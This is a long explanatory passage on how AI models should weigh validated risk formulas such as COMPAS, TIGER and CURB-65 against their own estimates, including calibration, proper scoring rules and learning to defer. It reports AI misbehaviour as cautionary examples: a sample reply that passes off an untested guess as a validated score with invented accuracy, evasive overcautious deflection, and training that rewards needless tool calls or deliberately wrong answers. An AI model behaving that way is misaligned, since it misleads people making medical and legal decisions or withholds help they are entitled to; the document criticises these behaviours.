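Singh and Castillo also asked whether equally accurate formulas agree about individuals. In theory, they may not. If two formulas each make correct yes/no predictions for 70% of prisoners and their mistakes never overlap, they disagree about 60% of prisoners, and a man's rating could depend on which formula the prison bought. In the Catalan data, similarly accurate models agreed much more than in the worst case. When models disagree about someone, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk that any model gives.

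That proposal is fair only if it applies to everyone. A lawyer who asks an assistant the same question five times and quotes the lowest answer isn't following such a rule, and an opponent could just as easily quote the highest. The assistant should refuse to help select an estimate this way, and if the lawyer asks it to try again, it should say how much its answers vary.

In some places the law sets the consequences of a risk score, regardless of how accurate the score is. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* describes the rule in Louisiana, where most prisoners sentenced under the old parole system can now seek parole only if a tool called TIGER rates them low risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though some would be ineligible for other reasons. Researchers and officials had designed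 TIGER to identify who needed classes, therapy or job training.

Calvin Alexander, the prisoner in the headline, uses a wheelchair and had taken the courses the board wanted. He lost his parole hearing because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Most of the facts TIGER uses, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, are about a prisoner's past, and none of them cover efforts at rehabilitation. Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021, before the rule took effect. The board released him, and nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

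One success cannot show that the score was wrong, because most people with a moderate rating may well stay out of trouble. But a hearing can consider facts such as Alexander's blindness and disability, which might have justified an override, although they are less decisive for drug offences than for burglary. Louisiana's rule gives nobody the power to consider them. If the lawyer's client were in Louisiana, an AI estimate of his risk would be almost useless. The assistant should instead find his TIGER rating and help the lawyer check the recorded facts behind it.

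The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk. Singh and Castillo explain that such systems must be shown to be appropriately accurate, robust and resilient to inconsistencies. A prison service would have trouble showing this for a general assistant if its estimates changed with the wording of the question.

### The answer for the lawyer

The assistant should begin with the COMPAS score in the client's file, because the board will see it too. Suppose it is 3 out of 10 for general reoffending, which falls in the low-risk range of 1 to 4. To turn the score into a probability, the assistant needs a study that followed people with similar scores after release, preferably in New York, because a 3 does not mean a 30% chance of reoffending.

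If it found that 25 in 100 such men had a new arrest within three years, and 4 in 100 had one for a violent felony, it might write:

"His COMPAS score is 3 out of 10, which is low risk. In a study of men released on parole in New York, about 25 in 100 with a score like his were arrested again within three years, and about 4 in 100 for a violent felony. Nobody can tell from the score whether he would be arrested again. Could you check the 2009 charge? Page 12 lists it as a conviction, but according to page 31 the court dismissed it. If it was wrongly entered into COMPAS as a conviction, his score may be too high."

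Those rates are invented for the example. If the assistant could not find a suitable study, it should give the score and its category, then the rearrest rate for all New York parolees, and explain that the second figure is not specific to him. It should not offer the 2022 model as an alternative. Laqueur and Copus built that model to evaluate the board and say they are not advocating its use in parole decisions. The model also includes race, which the board cannot legally consider, although they ran a version without it.

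The assistant's reading of the file is more useful for preparing the case than for producing a rival percentage. It can look for mistakes in the record, list the courses he has finished, and point out a gap in his release plan that a commissioner is likely to ask about. If the lawyer insists on the assistant's own estimate, it can give a rough range, labelled as untested, and should warn that its stated reasons may not be what produced the estimate.

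GPT-5's result is promising but does not meet the standard for preferring an AI estimate. The sample was small, and the study used a transcript, whereas the lawyer has a file. The lawyer also wants a percentage, which a better ranking alone would not provide.

The AI advisor should also tell the lawyer that a low score may not win the case. Laqueur and Copus describe how the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy organisation, reviewed 168 hearings at which the New York board refused parole. Most of the prisoners had low COMPAS scores and good records in prison, but the board refused them because of the original crime. Preparing the client to talk about the robbery may help him more than refining the estimate of his risk.

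### Why a parole board may need a different answer

A board makes thousands of these decisions, so it has far more to gain from good predictions than one lawyer does. In the 2022 study, the New York board's decisions were only weakly related to predicted risk. Laqueur and Copus estimate that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests, even if the men it refused were twice as risky as the model predicted. Boards may properly consider things other than risk, such as punishment, so not every departure from predicted risk is a mistake.

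Unlike the lawyer, a board can also test an AI's estimates on its own past hearings. It has the transcripts and can obtain records of later arrests, so it can compare the AI with COMPAS on the same people. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases. That is the wrong comparison for a board, because an AI that agreed perfectly with past decisions would repeat any errors in them.

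If the AI outperformed the formula in a large, fair test, a board would have a good reason to use it that the lawyer lacks today. But the board would also have a greater duty to the prisoner than the lawyer does, because the lawyer can ignore a bad estimate, but if the board refuses to release a prisoner because of one, he may spend another two years in prison. He needs to know the real grounds so that he can dispute them, and GPT-5's explanations did not reliably provide them.

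A board could avoid most of this difficulty by starting with people it has just refused to release. It could run the AI on their transcripts and have commissioners reconsider anyone whom both the AI and the formula rate as low risk. A mistaken estimate would then take up some of the commissioners' time, and they would still have to give their own reasons for releasing or refusing each person.

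## What to tell the user about accuracy

A user cannot tell from a percentage alone how much to trust it. "17%" looks the same to the daughter whether it comes from CURB-65 or from the assistant's impression of the admission note, so the assistant has to tell her which method produced the number and what is known about that method's accuracy.

### Three claims that need different evidence

An assistant that talks about accuracy may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one does not support the others.

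| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the assistant could tell the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| The formula did well when researchers tested it | A validation study that reports who the patients were, how well the formula ranked them and how closely predicted risks matched death rates | "Researchers have tested this score on patients in several countries." |
| This AI model does well on the same task | A test of this model, with a similar prompt, on real patients whose outcomes it could not have known | "I haven't found any test of my own estimates for pneumonia." |
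| One of the two is better for this user | A test of both on the same patients, who resemble the user, with information available at the time | "I can't say which would be closer for your father. I'd use the score, because we know how it has done." |

Evidence about the AI model is often missing because models change faster than researchers can test them. Kuo and colleagues published their test of GPT-5.3 Instant in July 2026, the same month OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Smaller changes can also make a test out of date. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. In January, an update accidentally shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its "Extended" setting, and OpenAI restored it in February. A December test would not quite have described the system people were using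 in late January.

An assistant running on a new model should usually tell the user that nobody has measured its accuracy on this task. To claim that its estimate is less accurate than the score, it would need a study that compared the two. It can still recommend the formula, whose errors are better known. It can also mention that an older model overestimated deaths in another disease, as long as it presents this as a reason for caution and not as a measurement of its own accuracy.

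### Claiming too much and claiming too little

The assistant most obviously claims too much when it presents a guess as a score. If it writes "his risk score is 30%", the daughter will reasonably assume that researchers followed patients like her father and counted how many died.

An assistant can also invent a validation figure, or attach a real one to the wrong formula. For example, it might credit CURB-65 with an AUC of 0.84 in 14,199 patients, a result that belongs to the Pneumonia Severity Index. That figure comes from the patients whose data the developers used to build the index, so it isn't a validation result for either score. An assistant should quote an accuracy figure only when it has the source open.

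An assistant also misleads people when it understates its own accuracy. Suppose a hospital has tested an assistant on 3,000 of the hospital's pneumonia patients and found the assistant's estimates clearly more accurate than CURB-65. If the assistant tells a doctor there that it is "only an AI" and that the score is more reliable, the doctor may use the less accurate estimate. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that language models state less trust in an "LLM agent" than in a plain algorithm, so this kind of modesty may have little to do with evidence.

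An assistant might mention a formula to avoid answering. "Doctors use tools such as CURB-65 for this, so please ask his team" is true and looks responsible, but the assistant could calculate the score from the admission note. Declining is sometimes right, as with suicide risk, but the assistant should then say that it is declining and explain why.

### Why a convincing explanation is not evidence

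An AI usually gives reasons for its estimate, such as "He is 78 and confused, and his urea is high, so I'd put his risk at about 30%." This is persuasive because every fact in it is true and relevant, but the same facts would make 15% or 50% sound just as plausible. They explain why his risk is above average, but not why it should be 30%. CURB-65 gives 17% for the same three facts, based on how many patients with that score died.

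Asking for more reasoning does not seem to fix this. In the brain haemorrhage study, step-by-step reasoning barely changed the ranking of patients. In the parole study, GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions. Reasons are still worth giving because the user can check the facts in them.

People are also poor at judging an assistant by its arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. In most of the experiments, the advisor was a chatbot that the researchers had told which answer to defend. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a chatbot that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been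 wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%.

A conversation was also much more persuasive than a hint that just gave an answer, and flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. A formula's result is more like the hint, so the daughter may give more weight to 30% in a warm, well-argued paragraph than to 17% from a table, regardless of which estimate is more accurate.

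She can't correct this through experience, because she will see only one outcome, whereas a hospital can record thousands. If her father survives, that fits both figures. The experiments used questions with definite answers, and the first involved 123 students, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a medical forecast.

### How people respond to formulas and chatbots

Research has found that people can trust algorithms too little or too much. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people were more likely to follow the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which summarises this research, notes that experts in the field often distrust algorithms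 more than other people do.

If the father dies, his family may conclude that the score was wrong, even though 17 in 100 patients with three points died. They are less likely to conclude this if the assistant explained that figure beforehand. If people follow advice more readily when they think an algorithm produced it, calling an AI guess a "score" gives it more influence than it should have. The assistant may also need to explain to a doctor why not to dismiss the formula, and to a relative why it isn't certain.

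There is little research on whether people trust a chatbot more or less than a calculator. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), the closest study, compared a chatbot with a dashboard. Participants generally found the chatbot more useful but were no more confident in it, and they often saw the dashboard as closer to data they could inspect. A chat reply that shows the points behind a CURB-65 total has some of the same advantage.

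The survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that people generally trusted information from language models less than information from experts, online search, or friends and family, but more than information from newspapers and television. It also suggests that people may use a source they trust enough if a better one is harder to reach. The daughter is in this position late at night, when she can't reach the consultant by phone.

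General warnings probably don't help the user much. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested ways of telling people about the risks of using chatbots for health information. Explaining the mechanism had no significant effect on people's trust or on their confidence in deciding whether to rely on a chatbot. Across all four kinds of message, people became less comfortable relying on a chatbot for medical questions, compared with ordinary web search.

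Lowering the user's trust helps only when the advisor's answer is wrong, and a warning attached to every reply can't show her which answers are wrong. "Nobody has tested my estimates of pneumonia deaths" is more useful than "AI can make mistakes" because it is about the estimate she is reading.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the published principles on which Anthropic trains its Claude models, asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. It also forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. An assistant would create such an impression if it described CURB-65's validation studies at length and then gave its own estimate of 30%, leaving the user to assume that the studies supported that estimate. The constitution uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately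 vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people.

Claude may also disagree with official scientific bodies when the evidence supports doing so. It doesn't have to endorse a formula just because a guideline does, but it needs better grounds for disagreeing than a general impression of the case.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has similar rules. Under these rules, the assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding, and it should express uncertainty whenever that would affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high.

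The assistant can give the 17% as a number and express its doubts about that number in words. By default, it should express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages, unless someone asks for numbers. That default applies to doubt about an answer, so it doesn't rule out giving a prognosis, where the answer is itself a probability.

The document also ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one. This ranking is harder to apply, because a forecast of 17% is neither right nor wrong about one man. Judging whether the assistant should have given that forecast requires the outcomes of many patients.

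OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so some of the 2025 wording may have changed. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a target, not as a claim that OpenAI's models already behave this way.

An estimate can be honest in this sense and still be inaccurate. If a model reports a 30% risk of death with exactly the confidence it has, but its estimates tend to be twice the observed death rate, the daughter still gets the wrong idea of the risk. She needs to know whether anyone has checked the model's estimates against actual outcomes.

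### What the FDA expects doctors to be able to review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software in the United States. Its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains when software that advises health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely mainly on the software. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways, but it recommends that they provide:

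- the purpose of the software and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs and how to obtain them
- a plain description of how the method works, the data behind it and its results in validation studies
- anything missing or unusual in this patient's data.

An assistant that calculates CURB-65 can supply all of this. For its own estimate, it can list the facts it read and the ones it couldn't find, but it usually has no validation results and can't show how much weight it gave each fact. The FDA also advises developers to put the information most important to the decision first and keep further detail available, because too much information makes review harder.

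The guidance warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system, gets worse when people have to act urgently. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for a tool that predicts future heart problems from a few standard facts for a doctor to consider. But it still regulates the same tool as a device if the tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

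The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), points out that the guidance still focuses exclusively on tools for professionals, so none of this was written for the daughter. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce every requirement. The same list, shortened and put in plainer words, is a sensible starting point for a family.

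### Frequencies and ranges

The assistant should say "Of 100 patients with his score, about 17 died within 30 days and 83 survived" rather than "his risk is 17%", because the first version specifies the group, so the daughter can ask whether her father belongs in it. Giving both deaths and survivals also keeps the reply from sounding more alarming or more comforting than the evidence. The assistant should count out of 100 throughout, since "1 in 6" and "3 in 100" are hard to compare.

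A range needs an explanation, because it can mean several things. If the father's urea result were missing, "3 or 17 in 100" would reflect a fact that someone could look up. "Between 17 and 30 in 100" might reflect a disagreement between the formula and the AI. A confidence interval reflects the limited number of past patients. If a share *p* of *n* patients died, the 95% interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

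If 17% of 200 patients died, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 22%. With only 50 patients, it runs from about 7% to 27%. These sample sizes are invented, and the interval reflects only chance variation among past patients, not changes in treatment since then or differences between the father and those patients. "About 17 in 100" is therefore reasonable, while "17.0%" implies too much precision. OpenAI likewise asks for round numbers, words such as "about" and, where appropriate, ranges.

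### A poor reply and a good one

Suppose the daughter pastes in the admission note and asks, "What are Dad's chances?" He has three CURB-65 points, and the assistant's own untested estimate is about 30%. A poor reply might read:

> I'm sorry your father is unwell. His risk of dying is 29.6%, based on a validated clinical assessment. His age, confusion and raised urea indicate a severe infection affecting several organs. This method is 84% accurate. But I'm only an AI and can't predict outcomes, so I'd suggest talking to his doctors.

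A good reply might read:

> I'm sorry, this must be a worrying night. From the admission note, your father has 3 points on CURB-65, a score hospitals use for pneumonia. In the research behind the score, which is more than twenty years old, about 17 of every 100 patients with 3 points died within 30 days and about 83 survived. The figure may be different today. His points are for his age, his high urea and his confusion. Is the confusion new? If he was like this before he got ill, he has 2 points, and only about 3 in 100 patients with 2 points died. Nobody can tell from a score which group he'll be in, but his doctors can see how he is responding to treatment, so it's worth asking them tonight how worried they are and whether you should come now.

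| Poor reply | Good reply | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Calls an AI estimate "a validated clinical assessment" | Names the score and lists the points | She can look up CURB-65 and check the total |
| Gives 29.6% with no time period | Gives about 17 in 100 within 30 days, and the number who survived | The decimal suggests false precision, and a risk means little without a period |
| Claims to be "84% accurate" | Describes what happened to patients with the same score | The 84% is another formula's AUC, which is not the share of predictions that were right |
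| Uses his symptoms to make the figure sound certain | Uses them to ask whether the confusion is new | Her answer could change the figure from 17 to 3 in 100 |
| Makes a prediction, then says an AI can't predict | Names a particular weakness, the age of the research | She can take a specific weakness into account |
| Tells her to consult his doctors | Suggests what to ask them | She may have to decide tonight whether to travel |

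The good reply leaves out the assistant's own 30%. This would be a lie of omission if the assistant had a definite reason for the higher figure, such as a line in the note about plans to put him on a ventilator. In that case, it should tell her that fact and what it means. A general impression of unknown accuracy adds much less, and it could lead her to average a tested figure with an untested one.

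### When the user asks only for the AI's opinion

She may write back, "I don't want a formula. What do you think?" The assistant has its own estimate, so it would be dishonest to say it has none or to present the 17% as its own. It could reply, "Based on the whole note, I'd guess that 20 to 35 in 100 patients like him would die within a month, but I don't know of any test of how accurate my guesses are. The score's figure is 17 in 100, and I'd rely on that more."

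OpenAI asks the assistant to present an opinion as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty about it. That suits questions of taste, such as which ice cream is best, but not a man's chance of survival. Saying "That's just my view" would not tell her that the estimate is untested. The assistant should include the sentence about the score because it could change what she believes. If she still doesn't want to hear about it, the assistant should drop the subject.

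The estimate should also stay the same if she answers, "But he's strong, he'll be fine, won't he?" Only a new fact about him is a reason to change it. Both companies rule out comforting white lies, but the assistant doesn't have to give her numbers she doesn't want. Anthropic gives the example of a patient who wants to explore a diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. The assistant can ask the daughter what she would find helpful to know.

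An AI advisor should respond to a question about suicide risk the same way whether the user asks for its opinion or a score. It should still help the woman worried about her brother keep him safe, without estimating the risk as a percentage.

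## Training an assistant to make the choice

A company could put all of this advice into an assistant's instructions, but instructions work unevenly. The warnings Watanabe and colleagues tried helped one model but made another too cautious. Training changes the model itself. A developer can give the model example answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely.

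The desired behaviour has six parts, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. Researchers have tested some of these parts separately, but apparently not all six together.

| Part | What could teach it | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a formula exists | Questions about a patient's risk, with a reward for finding the right calculator | Yes, on invented cases that always had a suitable calculator |
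| Check that it fits | Pairs of cases that differ in one fact that rules the formula out | No, a proposal |
| Calculate it | Worked examples, then a reward for the correct score | Yes |
| Estimate its own accuracy | Past patients, with the model's probabilities scored against what happened | Yes, on hospital records |
| Choose between the formula and its own estimate | Past patients with the outcome, the formula's result and the AI estimate | Only for choices between other kinds of program |
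| Report truthfully | Written principles, example dialogues and checks against a log of what the assistant did | Companies train on general principles; the rest is a proposal |

### Finding and calculating the formula

Correct calculation is the easiest part to reward, because code can check the answer. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first trained a model to imitate the step-by-step solutions in *MedCalc-Bench*, then rewarded it for each correct score. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) generated 10,000 practice problems for the same purpose. In Krohn-Grimberghe's table of published results, a model with only 3 billion parameters got 51% on *MedCalc-Bench* after this kind of training, about the same as GPT-4 with a worked example.

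An assistant that can run code needs less of this training and has more to gain from practice at picking the right calculator and entering the right facts. *RiskAgent* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to use 387 risk calculators from the medical website MDCalc. The training examples covered choosing from a shortlist, entering the facts in the right format, restating the result and looking for mistakes. On multiple-choice questions whose answer was a figure, the model chose the right calculator 98% of the time but entered the facts correctly only 71% of the time. It still answered 76% of the questions correctly, probably because a wrong input can lead to the right option. OpenAI's o1 answered 59% correctly without the calculators.

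GPT-4o picked values for each calculator's inputs, and MDCalc's output was used as the correct answer. The model being trained therefore learned to agree with the formula, whether or not the formula is right about real patients. Every case had a suitable calculator by design, so the model got no practice recognizing when none fits.

To teach an assistant when a formula applies, a developer could write pairs of cases that differ in one respect. In one, the 78-year-old father caught pneumonia at home, so CURB-65 applies. In the other, the pneumonia began after ten days in hospital, and the assistant should notice that the score was developed by studying pneumonia caught in the community. The assistant would earn the reward only if it used the score in the first case and declined to use it in the second. Experts would have to write or check the answers, because a calculator can't mark them.

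### Rewarding useful calls only

If a developer rewarded every calculator call, the assistant would learn to defer to formulas out of habit. It would calculate a score that doesn't fit the case, or offer one to a person in distress, because the call would earn the reward whether or not it was appropriate. This could be hard to notice, because citing a formula looks responsible.

Rewarding only the final answer does not prevent unnecessary tool calls, because the model loses no reward for making them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way used tools increasingly often, eventually by 65%. Access to tools could also reduce accuracy. On easy arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 was right 98% of the time without tools and 86% with them, and GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 95%. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the researchers chose the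 easy problems by how well each model had done without tools.

Zeng and colleagues trained a model to prefer correct answers that used fewer calls, which cut its calls by 83% and raised its accuracy slightly. When they included efficiency in the reward, calls fell by 61% to 67% with no loss of accuracy.

A model can also learn to call a tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where it does not. In one version of the training data, every factual question carried a meaningless web-index tag. The agent learned to search when it saw the tag, and adding the tag to school maths problems raised its search rate from 1% to 40%. An assistant might similarly learn to run CURB-65 whenever a message looks like an admission note.

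A correct answer earned one point, and the researchers then began subtracting half a point for each call that another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. Searches on the maths problems fell below 1%, and accuracy did not drop. The agent had overused only the tool it had learned to use well, so an assistant that has mastered calculators may need this penalty more than one that uses them poorly.

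*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether. *ToolVision* (2026), a study of tools for analysing images, first measures whether each question needs them. The model answers the question sixteen times with its tools disabled, and training rewards tool use only where a comparison with those answers shows that tools help.

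A developer could copy this for risk formulas, but should change which calls are penalized. These studies count a call as wasteful if the model could have answered correctly without it. But a CURB-65 result that only confirms the assistant's own estimate still gives the daughter something she can check. The penalty should apply when a formula doesn't fit the person or can't help the user, not just because its result agrees with the assistant's estimate.

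### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

To learn how accurate its own estimates are, a model needs practice at giving probabilities and a reward that favours honest ones. Suppose a patient's true risk of death is 10%. If the model gives the probability *p*, its expected Brier penalty is

0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × *p*².

Saying 10% gives 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09. Saying 40% gives 0.036 + 0.144 = 0.18, twice as much. Saying 0% gives 0.10, so the score also penalizes false certainty. No answer does better than 10%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

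A reward of 1 for a correct yes-or-no answer and 0 for a wrong one does not reward a model for giving accurate probabilities. If a patient has a 10% risk of dying, "He will survive" is right 90% of the time whether the model puts the risk at 0%, 10% or 40%, so training never corrects the percentage. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained with this reward will become overconfident.

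In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on 20,000 factual questions, once with a right-or-wrong reward and once with a Brier penalty added. The two versions were about equally accurate, at 63% and 62%. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward alone and 0.03 with the Brier penalty. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error was 0.40 before training. It rose to 0.46 with the right-or-wrong reward alone and fell to 0.21 with the Brier penalty. An error of 0.21 is still large, so a model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another.

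The log score is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so the penalty is infinite if the model gave that outcome 0%. Damani and colleagues show that adding the log score to a reward for correct answers can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model reports 50% confidence. It earns 0.5 on average for correctness and loses 0.69 on the log score, for a total of −0.19. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports 0% confidence, its total is 0, which is higher. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

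This problem doesn't arise when the question is fixed, as in "Will this patient die within 30 days?", because the model can't pick an easier event to predict. But the wrong forecast can still score better on a single patient. If a patient with a 10% risk dies, the Brier penalty is 0.81 for saying 10% and only 0.36 for saying 40%. The training needs many patients because honest forecasts score best only on average.

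### Training on what happened to patients

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, used the log score on records from 702 hospital admissions. They cut each record at a random moment before the patient went home or died. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions from the earlier notes, such as whether the patient would need dialysis or die during the stay, and found the answers in the later notes. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 6,400 of the resulting 6,900 questions and tested it on the other 500.

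| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 24.8% chance for every event | 0.200 | not reported | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5, no special training | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.795 |

Before training, the model ranked events by likelihood much better than chance, but its probabilities were no more useful than assigning every event the average rate. Training cut the calibration error by about two-thirds. The trained model's lead over GPT-5 is far too small to distinguish from chance with 500 questions.

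GPT-5 did well without special training, a more encouraging result for AI estimates than those of the brain haemorrhage and cancer studies. However, the calibration figure combines many kinds of event. A model that overestimated deaths and underestimated transfusions could look well calibrated overall and still mislead the daughter. Turtel and colleagues also did not test a published risk score, so an assistant can't use their results to decide when its own estimate is better than a formula's. They all work at Lightning Rod Labs and used its software for the training. They note that both models may have been exposed to these hospital records before.

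A second study found that reasoning before answering can make a model's probabilities less useful. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b to reason about 3,228 intensive-care patients and then predict whether each would die in hospital. The probability the model internally assigned to its answer, as opposed to a percentage it wrote, was at least 99.98% for every patient. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer repeated it.

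Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to set out the evidence for each outcome separately and give no verdict before its prediction. The model first imitated examples based on the writing of larger models. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for giving higher risks to patients who had the outcome than to those who did not, and penalized it using a log score based on each probability and what happened. The table shows the two datasets on which the researchers also tested GPT-5.1, which stated its probabilities as numbers.

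| Method | Death in hospital: AUC | Calibration error | Sepsis within 6 hours: AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 0.697 | 0.427 | 0.566 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.1, no special training | 0.839 | 0.085 | 0.722 | 0.161 |
| TRIAGE after imitating examples | 0.869 | 0.190 | 0.889 | 0.149 |
| TRIAGE after reinforcement learning | 0.873 | 0.044 | 0.893 | 0.039 |

Imitation produced nearly all the improvement in ranking, but the probabilities became accurate only in the second stage. Across the study's five datasets, average calibration error was 0.180 after the first stage and 0.038 after the second. The first stage may have caused some of the earlier error, because the researchers included extra examples of the rarer outcome, which makes that outcome look more common than it is.

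The finished model ranked patients about as well as GRU-D, a specialised network for medical records, which had AUCs of 0.871 and 0.897. So training on outcomes can make a small language model perform about as well as a conventional trained model, at least on records like those it learned from. The daughter's assistant would need similar training on pneumonia patients and then testing against CURB-65.

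A model can improve greatly and still do worse than a simple baseline. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) retrained small language models that predict a patient's risk from a clinical note. The training penalised confident mistakes and pulled each patient's predicted risk towards the observed rate among patients with similar notes. The Brier score improved from 0.032 to 0.015 for death within 7 days of leaving hospital, and from 0.064 to 0.038 for death within 30 days. In four of five tasks, the method was also the least likely to confidently predict a low risk for patients who went on to have the outcome.

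But only 0.88% of these patients died within 7 days and 2.87% within 30. Predicting the average rate for every patient would have scored about 0.009 and 0.028, better than the retrained model in both cases. The retrained model probably did worse because its training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which pushes predicted risks up. Developers should compare a retrained model with the base rate as well as with the earlier version of the model.

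### Learning to defer

Once an assistant has both its own estimate and the formula's result, it has to choose between them. Computer scientists call this problem learning to defer. The standard rule comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, who had human experts such as radiologists in mind. The model should hand over a case when its own expected error is higher than the expert's. With a formula in place of the expert, the assistant should use the formula when

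expected loss of the formula on cases like this < expected loss of the AI estimate on cases like this.

In the father's case, CURB-65 gives 17% and the assistant estimates 30%. Suppose a hospital finds 200 past patients with the same two figures, and 40 of them (20%) died. By the Brier formula from Recht's argument, the average penalty is 0.16 + 0.03² = 0.1609 for CURB-65 and 0.16 + 0.10² = 0.17 for the assistant, so the assistant should use CURB-65. If 52 had died (26%), the assistant's estimate would have had the lower penalty.

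The break-even point is 23.5%, halfway between the two figures. With 40 deaths among 200 patients, the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 26%, which includes the break-even point, so even 200 closely matched patients would not be enough to decide between the two methods. In practice, the assistant has to learn from broader groups. The hospital could also do better than either method by using 20%, the best figure for these patients.

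Mozannar and Sontag's method needs the facts, the outcome and the expert's prediction for each past case. Human predictions are expensive to collect, but code can calculate a formula's result for any old record that contains the inputs. The method treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give. Training always encourages the correct answer, and it also encourages deferring, but only when the expert was right about the case. Learning to answer and to defer together lets a small model focus on the cases that the expert gets wrong.

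*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) tested deferral between two AI systems. A small specialised text classifier handled most cases and passed some to GPT-5-nano. The two tasks were spotting sentences that describe a drug's side effects and classifying treatment outcomes from hospital discharge summaries. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases found with the share of flags that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

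| Task | Specialised classifier | GPT-5-nano | Learned deferral | Cases passed to GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.928 | 7% |
| Treatment outcomes | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.980 | 16.8% |

GPT-5-nano was much worse than the classifier overall at spotting side effects, but it still helped by catching vaguely worded ones that the classifier missed. Likewise, a formula that is less accurate than an AI overall might be the better choice for some cases. The gains are small, though. On treatment outcomes, learned deferral got 275 of 279 cases right, compared with 270 for GPT-5-nano alone. Two other language models supplied the reference answers for that task, which may have favoured GPT-5-nano.

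This system chooses between text classifiers, not between an assistant and a risk score. The difference matters because the system's best clue for when to defer was the classifier's own uncertainty. A classifier that is only 50% sure what a sentence means may well be wrong, but a model that gives a patient a 50% chance of dying may be right about the risk. A probability near 50% is therefore not a reason to defer to a formula.

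Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, came closer to training an assistant to choose. Their model diagnosed chest X-rays with the help of six imperfect diagnostic programs. Its reward was based on the Brier score, with 0.1 added when it was right and the majority of the programs it consulted were wrong, and 0.1 subtracted when it was wrong and the majority were right. Overriding the majority therefore raised its expected reward only if it was right more than half the time. The same condition applies when people override a formula.

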